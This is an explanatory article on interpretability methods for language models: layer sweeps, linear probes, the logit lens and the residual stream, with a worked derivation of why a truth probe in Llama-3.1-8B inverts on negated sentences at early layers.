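# Layer sweeps in language models: how the layer at which a signal is read changes what it appears to mean

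## The residual stream, linear probes and the layer sweep

A layer sweep repeats one measurement of a language model's internal activity at every layer. Researchers use it to find out how far into the network a piece of information, such as whether a statement is true, can first be detected. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained simple classifiers to separate true statements about cities from false ones, using the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. The layer-4 classifier separated them almost perfectly, but when the same kind of statement contained a "not", it labelled nearly all the true ones false and the false ones true. Classifiers from some later layers labelled these statements correctly.

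The sentences are the same at every layer, but the vector given to the classifier changes because each layer modifies it slightly. Most of what researchers know about such changes comes from open models with 0.1 to 27 billion parameters (Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion), so it may not apply to the largest systems.

### One token's path through the model

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage,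 Nanda and colleagues, 2021) develops this way of describing transformers in detail.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and it is the only place where token positions exchange anything. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, associate it with transforming features and retrieving stored facts. If h(l) is the hidden state after l layers, then

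h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

In the usual design, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added its output. Suppose the stream has only three numbers, (2, 0, 1). Attention adds (0, 1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 0, −1), which leaves (2, 1, 0). The first number is unchanged, attention has changed the second from 0 to 1, and the MLP has erased the third by adding its negative.

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector. The model then multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. (Layers also normalise what they read, which the formula leaves out.)

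The formula means that a hidden state is the embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added since. The stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues note that information added by one layer persists until another layer actively deletes it. Attention in these models only looks backwards, so the last token of a sentence is the only one in it that can have gathered information from the whole sentence, which is why Poulis and colleagues took their measurements at the final full stop.

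### Reading a hidden state

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. For example, a probe that predicts whether a statement is true might have the weights (2, −1). If the hidden state is (1, 0.5) after the average over the training examples is subtracted, the sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.82 that the statement is true. The weights form a vector, and "truth direction" often refers to this vector. Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each layer, training on 1,116 city statements and testing on 478 others. A model with 32 layers therefore yields 32 directions, which need not be the same.

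A simpler way to get a direction, which requires no fitting, is to take the class-mean difference. This is the average hidden state of one class minus that of the other, at one layer. Suppose two true statements have the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two false ones have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) for the true statements and (1, 1) for the false ones. The difference is (3, 0), so in this example the averages differ only in the first number.

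A fitted probe and the difference between class means can give different directions for the same data, because fitting adjusts the probe's weights to cancel interference from other features. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the two classified about equally well in the larger models they tried. They also added each direction to the hidden states of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B and measured how far this moved the model toward calling them true. When the directions came from statements about cities and were tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary, the class-mean difference moved the model 77% of the way to its usual verdict on true statements, and the fitted probe's direction moved it 13%.

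AUROC, the standard score for a probe, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, whereas 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order, so the probe has separated the classes perfectly but with the sign reversed. The layer-4 probe on negated statements scored close to 0.

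Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. It is 0.71 for the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), 0 for the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3), and −1 for (1, 0) and (−2, 0). In a space of 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between two directions in a language model is therefore much larger than chance would typically produce, even though it would look like a poor match in two dimensions.

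The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state to show which token that state would favour if the model stopped there. It needs no labels or training. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in the post *interpreting GPT* (2020), with examples from GPT-2. In the middle layers, the lens often showed a sensible guess at the next word, which later layers refined. But when the next word should have been a repeat of the rare word "plasma", that word ranked first only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried some trace of it all along.

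A blank reading from the logit lens is thus weak evidence that information is missing. The method assumes that early layers represent information in the same coordinates as the output step, and often they do not. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) measured this mismatch in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. For each of 203 words, it compared the direction the output step uses to score the word with the direction that, when added at a given layer and passed through the later layers, raises the word's score most on average. The mean cosine between the two was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

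### The sweep and its plot

A sweep repeats any of these measurements at every layer, or at a stated set of layers, and plots the score against the layer. To put models of different sizes on one plot, researchers divide the layer's number by the total number of layers to get its depth, so layer 4 of 32 has a depth of 0.125. Some papers count the embedding as layer 0 and others give that number to the first layer after it, so "layer 12" in two papers may refer to layers that are one apart.

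*How Much is Left?* (2026) shows a typical curve for probes that estimate how many tokens Qwen3-4B has left to write when solving school mathematics problems. Their error is high in the early layers, falls through the middle third of the network and levels off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The probe on the embedding does badly, so the current token alone is not enough to predict the remaining length. An earlier study found layers 8 to 15 most informative for a similar quantity, and the paper sensibly assumes that which layers are most informative depends on the set-up.

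The curve also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts about cities approached a perfect score in the early to middle layers, while probes for the correctness of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" improved much later. A common shortcut is to skip the sweep and use a middle layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the view behind this, that the middle layers are richest in information. The shortcut would have worked for the facts about cities but could easily have missed the signal for arithmetic.

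A sweep can also intervene at each layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models, and separately swapped neighbouring layers. Removing the first layer severely damaged the predictions, while removing a middle layer had little effect. Across their interventions, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy.

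### Three questions about one curve

People use such plots to infer where a piece of information can be read, where the model computes it, and where it affects the output. A curve of probe scores shows only where the information can be read.

Because the residual stream accumulates each layer's output, a fact written at layer 5 can still be readable at layer 30, so a high score at layer 30 does not mean that layer 30 helped compute it. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by training its classifiers on what each layer adds, the difference h(l+1) − h(l), which removes much of the information already in the stream. This still does not fully isolate computation, because attention may have copied a finished result from another token. In that case, a jump in the curve at the last token shows when the result arrived there, after being computed at an earlier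 layer and a different token.

To learn whether information in the hidden state affects the output, a researcher has to change that information. The usual methods are steering (adding a direction to the hidden state during a run), ablation (removing a direction) and activation patching (copying a hidden state from one run into another).

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows how far the answers can diverge. Darade and Thorat trained small ten-layer transformers to report a chosen digit of a number written in a chosen base. This task has a known formula: divide the number by the base raised to the digit's position, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by the base. The models got 99.83% of new cases right. At layer 2, linear probes at the token that names the digit's position explained 96% of the variance in the formula's quotient, which made it look as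 if the models followed the formula step by step.

The next experiment replaced what the output positions read from that token with what they would have read in another run. When the other run differed only in the number or only in the base, the answer never changed. When it differed only in the digit position, the answer switched to the other run's in 99.84% of cases. So the quotient was readable at that token, but the output took only the digit position from it. Probes also recovered the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree from untrained networks. These are tiny models doing one kind of calculation, and the result proves only that a quantity can be readable at a token without the output using it from there.

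A real language model can also carry a signal that is readable at a position where the model doesn't use it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The lens shows "Texas" at the word "Dallas" and again at the position where the model is about to answer. Across their set of such questions, swapping the state or country at the city's name redirected the answer in up to 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use this information at the answer position. In simpler questions about a country's capital, edits at the country's name stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because later tokens had already received the information. In the Dallas example, "Texas" becomes the top word at the city's name only from layer 28. If the same cut-off applies there, the lens shows "Texas" most clearly after edits at the city's name have stopped affecting the answer.

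Probes can also do poorly at layers that influence the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count the objects in a picture, object tokens in the middle layers influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count easily, but changing those tokens had little effect. Failed interventions also need careful interpretation. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, steering along the probe's direction changed nothing at any strength, but patching entire hidden states changed behaviour at certain layers.

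### Four things that studies call hallucination

A probe learns whatever its labels mark, and under the name of hallucination studies have used at least four kinds of label.

| Label | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| False supplied statement | The model reads "The city of Chicago is in Canada." | The facts; the model has written nothing |
| Wrong generated answer | Asked where Chicago is, the model writes "Canada". | The model's answer set against the correct one |
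| Claim the source does not support | A document dates Google's founding to 2001; the model writes 1998. | The model's answer set against the document |
| Unfamiliar entity | The question concerns a footballer who does not exist. | Whether the model could have learned of the entity, before it answers |

Marks and Tegmark study supplied statements and expressly exclude correct question answering from what they mean by truth. Poulis and colleagues also distinguish their work from research on whether a model's own output is correct. Supplied and generated answers are easy to confuse when an experimenter feeds the model a wrong answer. That answer is still supplied, and a probe that detects it may be detecting text that the model would never have written. Generated answers also differ from one another, and *HACK* (2025) singles out the errors that a model makes even though it has the right knowledge.

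In the Google example, from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the answer 1998 is factually correct but still counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) states separate rules for faithfulness and factual correctness. An answer fails the faithfulness rule if it contains even one claim that the reference does not support. The factual correctness rule allows an unsupported claim if it is true and does not contradict the reference.

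A model can be unfamiliar with an entity without making an error. If it replies that it has never heard of the footballer, that reply isn't false. Models also make mistakes about very famous people. A probe trained on this label may measure familiarity rather than error, though errors are more likely when the entity is unfamiliar.

Researchers use "hallucination" inconsistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that early work on text generation used the term for output unfaithful to a source, and that most papers now give a single error rate with no breakdown. "Extrinsic hallucination" used to mean adding something that the source could not confirm. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer scheme in which it means a response that the model's training data do not support. Two sweeps for "hallucination" that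 peak at different layers may therefore both be right, because one detects that a sentence is false and the other that a name is unfamiliar to the model.

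## What happens to a signal between one layer and the next

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so simple arithmetic gives the change in a class-mean difference from one layer to the next. Averaging the formula for h(l+1) over the true statements, averaging it over the false ones and subtracting gives

d(l+1) = d(l) + D(l)

Here d(l) is the class-mean difference at layer l, and D(l) is the layer's average output for the true statements minus its average output for the false ones. The identity is exact no matter how complicated the layer's computation is, as long as the researcher uses the same statements at both layers.

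Suppose the true statements average (5, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), so d(l) is (4, 0). The layer then adds (1, 4) on average to the true statements and (1, 1) to the false ones. Whatever it adds equally to both classes cancels, so D(l) is (0, 3) and the new class-mean difference is (4, 0) + (0, 3) = (4, 3).

D(l) can differ from zero because the layer reacts to a difference already in the residual stream, or because attention brings in evidence from earlier tokens. It can also reflect a property that only correlates with the label. If the true statements in a dataset happen to mention better-known cities, a layer that adds information about fame will rotate the "truth direction" even if it computes nothing about whether the statements are true.

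The identity holds for the usual design, in which attention and the MLP read a normalised copy of the stream but add their output to the stream itself. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) use it in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* to measure what each layer contributes in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. It fails for "post-norm" models, which rescale the sum after every addition (*SiameseNorm*, 2026). It also needs changing for some new models. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model analysed in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. In this design, described in *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), the model computes the weights from the earlier outputs, so the weights can differ between statements and the class differences no longer simply add up.

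### What an old probe reads at the next layer

Suppose a researcher trains a probe with weights w at layer l and applies it unchanged one layer later. The gap it finds between the average true and the average false statement is

w·d(l+1) = w·d(l) + w·D(l)

The outcome depends on the direction of D(l) relative to w. In the table, d(l) is (4, 0) and w is (1, 0), so the probe starts with a gap of 4.

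| Case | D(l) | d(l+1) | Gap the old probe reads | Cosine between d(l) and d(l+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Rotation by addition | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Cancellation | (−4, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Reversal | (−7, 4) | (−3, 4) | −3 | −0.6 |

With rotation by addition, the class-mean difference turns by about 37 degrees, but the old probe's gap stays the same because a probe measures only movement along its own direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the same fact to explain why a probe trained on one model can still work on another at the same layer.

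After cancellation, the old probe can't separate the classes, but they are still 3 apart in the second dimension, and a newly trained probe would separate them there. A failed transfer between layers therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the distinction. After reversal, the old probe tends to score false statements above true ones, so its AUROC falls below 0.5.

The AUROC depends on both the gap and how widely the scores spread within each class. If each class's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998. If later layers add unrelated variation along w and the standard deviation grows to 4, the same gap gives an AUROC of 0.76.

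Accuracy can also fall sharply while the AUROC stays the same. In the example above, the true statements average 5 along w and the false ones 1, so a sensible cut-off is 3. If the next layer adds 6 to every value, the averages become 11 and 7. The ranking is unchanged, but the old cut-off now labels nearly every statement true.

Csordás and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the stream as a whole. They computed the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it adds to. They took a value near zero to mean that the layer was adding a new feature, a negative value to mean that it was erasing existing features, and a positive value to mean that it was strengthening them. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems, most layers in the first half tended to erase features. The cosine switched sharply from negative to positive around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened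 existing features.

They note that when a layer erases one feature while writing another, this measure shows only the erasure. The measure also gives little information about any particular class difference, because a layer can strengthen the stream overall and still cancel the small part of it that separates true from false.

### Growing vectors dilute old signals

A signal can also become weaker for later layers without any layer subtracting from it. Suppose a hidden state of length 50 has a component of size 5 along some direction, and later layers increase the vector's length to 200 without changing that component. A probe on the raw hidden state still reads 5. But attention and the MLP read a copy rescaled to a standard length, and in that copy the component is a quarter of its former size.

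Growth on this scale is ordinary. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post from 2023, reports that vector length in GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer on average. At that rate, a vector's length increases from 50 to 200 in about 32 layers. The post's favoured explanation is that normalisation makes it hard to cancel existing features but easy to overshadow them with slightly larger new ones.

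The same growth reduces the later layers' effect on the stream. Csordás and colleagues point out that, before training, every layer's output has the same expected length, so each layer changes the growing stream less than the one before. Training could compensate with larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of the contributions drops sharply near the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes that the length of a layer's output can be well above zero and the output can still have little effect. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the developers of Kimi call this problem dilution and designed their weighted sum to counter it.

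Dilution shrinks all the old components by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. A later layer can also have large weights for the direction that carries a signal, so dilution doesn't prove that the model doesn't use that signal.

Length also explains why a class-mean difference can turn a lot while the hidden states barely turn. A layer output of length 5, added at a right angle, turns a hidden state of length 50 by about 6 degrees and one of length 200 by about 1.4 degrees. But the class-mean difference is usually much shorter than the hidden states, because subtracting the means cancels everything the two classes share. If the difference has length 5, a D(l) of length 5 at a right angle turns it by 45 degrees.

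Whole hidden states stay similar across layers. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) compared the layers of 16 models with 70 million to 27 billion parameters, using 10,000 text passages for each model. They summarized the similarities as one number, which is 1 if every layer holds the same representation and equals the number of layers if all are unrelated. Models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 layers.

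Much of this results from adding the layers' outputs together. Even if each layer's output were unrelated to the others, a model with L layers would score 2L/(L+1), or 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of the 16 models scored 20 to 44% below that reference, largely because their layers' outputs resemble one another. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that the layers do nothing. Their similarity measure is also unaffected by any rotation of the whole space, so features can change direction even when the measured similarity is high.

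### Small turns accumulate

Suppose each layer turns the class-mean difference by about 26 degrees, so that its cosine with the previous layer's difference is 0.9. If every turn goes into a dimension the difference has not used before, the cosines multiply. After two layers the cosine with the starting direction is 0.81, and after twelve it is 0.9^12, or about 0.28. The final direction therefore has little in common with the first, even though each layer's direction is close to the one before it.

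If the layers add components without removing any, though, the original component remains in full. By layer 12, the class-mean difference is about 3.5 times as long, so the original component is only 0.28 of its length. The first layer's probe would measure the same gap between class means at layer 12 as at the first layer, and would still work unless the spread along its direction had grown. A low cosine between two layers' directions therefore doesn't prove that a probe from one will fail at the other.

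How far a signal's direction ends up from where it started depends on which way it turns at each layer, as well as on the size of the turns. If the same 26-degree turns all go the same way in a single plane, the direction has almost exactly reversed after seven layers, and after twelve its cosine with the starting direction has risen back to 0.64. If the turns alternate, the direction keeps returning to where it began. A plot of cosines between neighbouring layers would show a steady 0.9 in all of these cases.

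### How far directions turn in real models

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured the total turn in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The figures here come from the August 2026 revision, which added six models to the original May version and withdrew several claims. Henry used 17 concepts, including sentiment, certainty, negation and deception. Nearly all of them had 250 pairs of similar sentences, in which one sentence expresses the concept and the other is meant not to.

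At every layer, Henry computed the difference between the class means at the last token and a separation score, which is the distance between those means relative to the spread within the classes. The score rises and falls with depth, often more than once. Henry divided the network at the low points between peaks, which gave an average of 2.21 segments for each pairing of concept and model, and compared the direction of the class-mean difference at each segment's first and last layers. The companion paper *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) introduces these segments as the regions where a concept forms.

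The mean cosine between the start and end of a segment was 0.285, and the cosine was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 combinations of model and concept. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B, with no consistent trend by model size.

Two estimates of the same direction differ because each depends on the sentences in its sample. To measure this noise, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had a mean cosine similarity of 0.970. In an eighth, gemma-2-2b, it was only 0.760, apparently because the model spreads each concept over so many dimensions that 250 pairs are too few.

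The comparison with 0.970 somewhat overstates the case, as Henry acknowledges, because that figure comes from the layer where separation peaks and the estimate is cleanest. The estimate is noisier at the start of a segment, but a rough calculation suggests that the extra noise cannot explain the result. If the halves agreed at only 0.5 at the first layer and the noise at the two layers were independent, a direction that had not turned would still show a cosine of about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5 × 0.97). Agreement at the first layer would have to fall to about 0.08 to produce a cosine of 0.285.

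A more serious limit is that Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, so the method doesn't follow one feature through the network. A concept's direction may appear to turn because a layer rotates the feature, or because an early difference in word choice gives way to a later difference in meaning. Both appear in the identity as the same term, D(l).

Henry also took the absolute value of every cosine, so a complete reversal counts as no rotation. The paper's reason is that the sign of a direction depends on which class the researcher calls positive. That is true of a single direction, but if the labels stay the same at both layers, the sign of the cosine between the two directions is meaningful. Without the signs, the data don't show how often directions reverse, and the signed average could be lower than 0.285 but not higher.

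The result also depends on where the segments begin and end, since longer segments leave more room to turn. The sharpest turn between neighbouring layers hardly depends on segment length. Its average cosine is 0.62, which is a much larger turn than the 0.9 in the example above.

Henry describes the direction at a segment's end as "settled". In the 598 segments with a further layer after them, its cosine with the next layer's direction averaged 0.828. Five such steps into fresh dimensions would leave 0.39, so "settled" is a generous word for it, and Henry did not measure whether the direction lasts to the output. (Henry also ablated the directions, which tests their effect on later layers and not whether they turn.)

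Directions for different concepts appear to change together from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examined steering directions in models with 28 to 34 layers. Most directions bore little similarity to those for the same concept at distant layers. The exception was the direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. Yet the pattern of similarities among different directions at the same layer was much the same at every depth.

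Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found a possible mechanism in 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. Oskin fitted a rotation to the changes in ordinary tokens' hidden states between layers, without using concept labels. This rotation predicted how a whole set of concept directions moved, explaining 93% of the variance. The rotation comes from how a layer responds to small differences in its input. Part of that response stretches or shrinks a difference, and another part adds something at a right angle to it, as when a layer adds (0, 3) to (4, 0). If a layer does this to every difference, all the concept directions turn at once.

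By contrast, these models added their answer to the residual stream late, rather than forming it by rotating earlier content. In the late layers where the prediction takes shape, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change in the hidden state, and most of the later state was new content. The hidden state also became 1.74 times as long, which a rotation cannot cause.

### What different depths do

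Several groups have tried to say what kind of work goes on at each depth, which would help to explain why directions change where they do. Lad and colleagues proposed an influential account in 2024, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It has four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the few tokens just before the current one.
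2. **Feature engineering.** Up to about the middle, the model builds up information about meaning and context. Probes improve quickly here, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle, many neurons each raise the scores of certain tokens. Such neurons are most common at a depth of around 0.85.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the model appears to clear away features it no longer needs.

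The names of the stages are an interpretation of several measurements that change at similar depths. The layer-deletion experiments don't show that the layers do what those names suggest, and Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. They add that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that particular kinds of token may differ from the average.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, asked which layer gives the most useful summary of a text. They tested hidden states from every layer of several kinds of model, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, on 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2 to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer is too specialised in predicting the next token.

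This finding shows how useful the hidden states are to an outside classifier, not which layers the model itself relies on. Skean and colleagues connect the result to measures of how compressed the hidden states are, which are related to their intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent directions in which they vary), but that connection is also descriptive.

More recent work has focused on the shift from processing the context to forming a prediction. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested this shift by intervening in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models answered 144 questions of the form "Two months from March is". Steering the hidden state at the starting month towards another month changed the answer mainly when applied in the first two thirds of the layers. They also steered the hidden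 state at the last token towards those of questions with a different answer, which worked mainly in the last third.

These results are causal, but they can be interpreted in more than one way because the two edits act on different tokens. Once the last token has collected the starting month, an edit at the month's own position comes too late, as with Zahedi and colleagues' edits to country names in Gemma. The switch at two thirds may therefore partly reflect when information moves between tokens, as well as a change in what the layers do. Haim and McNamee also caution that they studied only one kind of task.

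They then tested direction and length separately. Replacing only the direction of the last token's hidden state still changed the answer in the late layers, but changing only its length did not at any layer. This fits how the output step works, since changing a vector's length scales all the token scores together, which alters the model's confidence but not which token ranks first. Direction-only edits at the input tokens failed at every layer. That is weaker evidence, because the edit replaced a token's whole direction with an average one and may have removed other information the model needed.

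Csordás and colleagues had already found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B with a different intervention. They skipped a layer for the earlier tokens only and measured how much the processing of later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for some special layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the current token. So in this much larger model, the first half seems to prepare information that other tokens can use, and the second half mostly refines the prediction at the current position.

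Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divide a model's layers into three phases. They studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced this correction because of "representational drift", or changes in how features are represented from layer to layer. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the corrected lens ranked the model's final prediction first at about 20% of positions after the first layer, while the plain logit lens showed almost nothing.

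Lombardo and colleagues then tracked which directions the correction relied on. These changed relatively quickly in the early layers (on average 20% of the total), slowly in the middle layers (59%) and quickly again in the final layers (21%). They interpret this as the model first collecting candidate tokens, then narrowing them down and finally writing the chosen token in a form that the output step can read.

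The phases describe where a learned lens finds the prediction. The division into three is partly built into the method, which looks for one boundary in each half of the network. Smooth curves with a single broad hump fit the measurements well, which gives the division some support. However, Lombardo and colleagues did not test by intervention whether the phases do what their interpretation suggests.

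Their results also complicate comparisons between models of different sizes. The middle phase grew with the number of layers, while the first grew slowly and the last hardly at all. A final phase of six layers would start at a relative depth of 0.79 in a 28-layer model and 0.91 in a 64-layer model. Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found that layers in a shallow and a deep Qwen model matched best when they were at the same relative depth. Comparing layers by relative depth is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but it may be least accurate near the output.

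The researchers agree that work on the prediction becomes more prominent late in the network, but they put the change at different depths. Lad and colleagues place it at about the middle, as do Csordás and colleagues, while Haim and McNamee place it two thirds of the way through. In Oskin's small models, the final answer became the top token and stayed there from layer 9 of 12, on average. Lombardo and colleagues put their last phase at nearly 0.8 of the network's depth. Some of this spread surely comes from measuring different things.

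Late layers also carry signals that have little immediate effect on the next token. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that only a narrow set of directions strongly affects the next token's score. Disturbing the directions closest to the prediction changed the output immediately. Disturbing a second group changed it only some tokens later. The remaining directions, which were the large majority, were weakly connected to the next token but still necessary for generating text. A class-mean difference in the last layers may therefore lie mostly in directions that barely affect the next token's score.

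None of these accounts predicts where the direction for a particular label will turn. They describe averages over many tokens, or a single task such as counting months, and an individual concept can behave differently. In Henry's data, the separation curve for each pair of concept and model had between one and seven segments.

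## A truth probe that reverses on negated sentences

The layer-4 probe, which sorts city statements almost perfectly but reverses when they contain "not", comes from a larger experiment. Poulis and colleagues tested how widely a single truth direction applies by varying the layer, the task and the wording of the prompt. They ran the same kind of sweep on nine tasks, using instruction-tuned versions of two Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion).

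Three tasks concern facts about cities: a single affirmative fact, a single negated one ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), and two facts joined by "and". Three more require counting, such as deciding whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. The last three are equations with one, two or three operations, and the false ones are off by at most 10.

Probes trained on affirmative facts in Llama-3.1-8B have an AUROC close to 0 on negated facts from layer 4 to layer 10, but it recovers in the middle layers. Each probe is tested on the same layer it was trained on, so the reversal must come from how that layer represents affirmative and negated sentences, rather than from directions rotating between layers.

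### Deriving the reversal

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described hidden states with a formula that accounts for it. After subtracting the average for the topic, and leaving out everything unrelated to truth, it amounts to

h = t·g·G + t·p·q·P

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G and P are perpendicular directions of length 1. The positive numbers g and q are the strengths of the two components at that layer.

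For affirmative statements p is +1, so the true ones sit at gG + qP and the false ones at the opposite point. The class-mean difference points along gG + qP, which can serve as the probe's weights. True negated statements sit at gG − qP, and the probe gives them the score

(gG + qP)·(gG − qP) = g² − q²

False negated statements get the same number with the opposite sign. The probe also works on negated statements if g is larger than q, but if q is larger, true negated statements score below false ones, so the probe inverts. The table shows this for g = 1 and q = 2, with probe weights of (1, 2).

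| Statement | t | p | t·p | Position along (G, P) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

P tracks truth multiplied by polarity, so its common name, the polarity direction, is misleading. A direction that tracked only polarity would give the first two statements the same value, so it could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones. In the table, t·p is +1 for the two statements that mention Paris and France, and −1 for the two that mention Paris and Australia. For these sentences, it marks whether the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence says it is.

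Marks and Tegmark had already proposed "close association" as a feature that would behave this way. Text probability would behave similarly. They found that in LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's log probability correlated with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative city statements and at −0.63 for negated ones. This is because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Poulis and colleagues write that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but it would be more exact to say that the probes capture something like association or probability, which agrees with truth only when the sentence is affirmative.

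### Checking the formula against real layers

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the hidden states lies along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for P and 0.10 for G. At layer 12, each had about 0.33. By layer 16, G had the larger share and P's was shrinking.

In the formula, with equal numbers of each kind of statement, the variance along G is g² and the variance along P is q². The gap between true and false negated statements, divided by the gap for affirmative ones, is (g² − q²)/(g² + q²). At layer 7 this ratio is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or −0.58. If the affirmative gap were four standard deviations, the probe would have an AUROC of 0.998 on affirmative statements and about 0.05 on negated ones. At layer 12 the predicted gap for negated statements is zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the probe should recover in later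 layers.

This calculation is an illustration, and the four standard deviations are an assumption. The two shares sum to only 0.48 at layer 7, so about half of the truth-related variance lies in other directions, which could strengthen or weaken the reversal. A fitted probe can also weight G and P differently from the class-mean difference. Still, the measured curve has the predicted shape, with an AUROC near 0 at layer 7, inversion up to layer 10 and good performance on negated facts in the middle layers. The formula explains the order of these changes better than it predicts the exact layer where the crossover occurs.

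In another model, LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw affirmative and negated city statements separate in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction in later layers. The formula produces this sequence if q starts much larger than g, equals it at some layer and then falls well below it.

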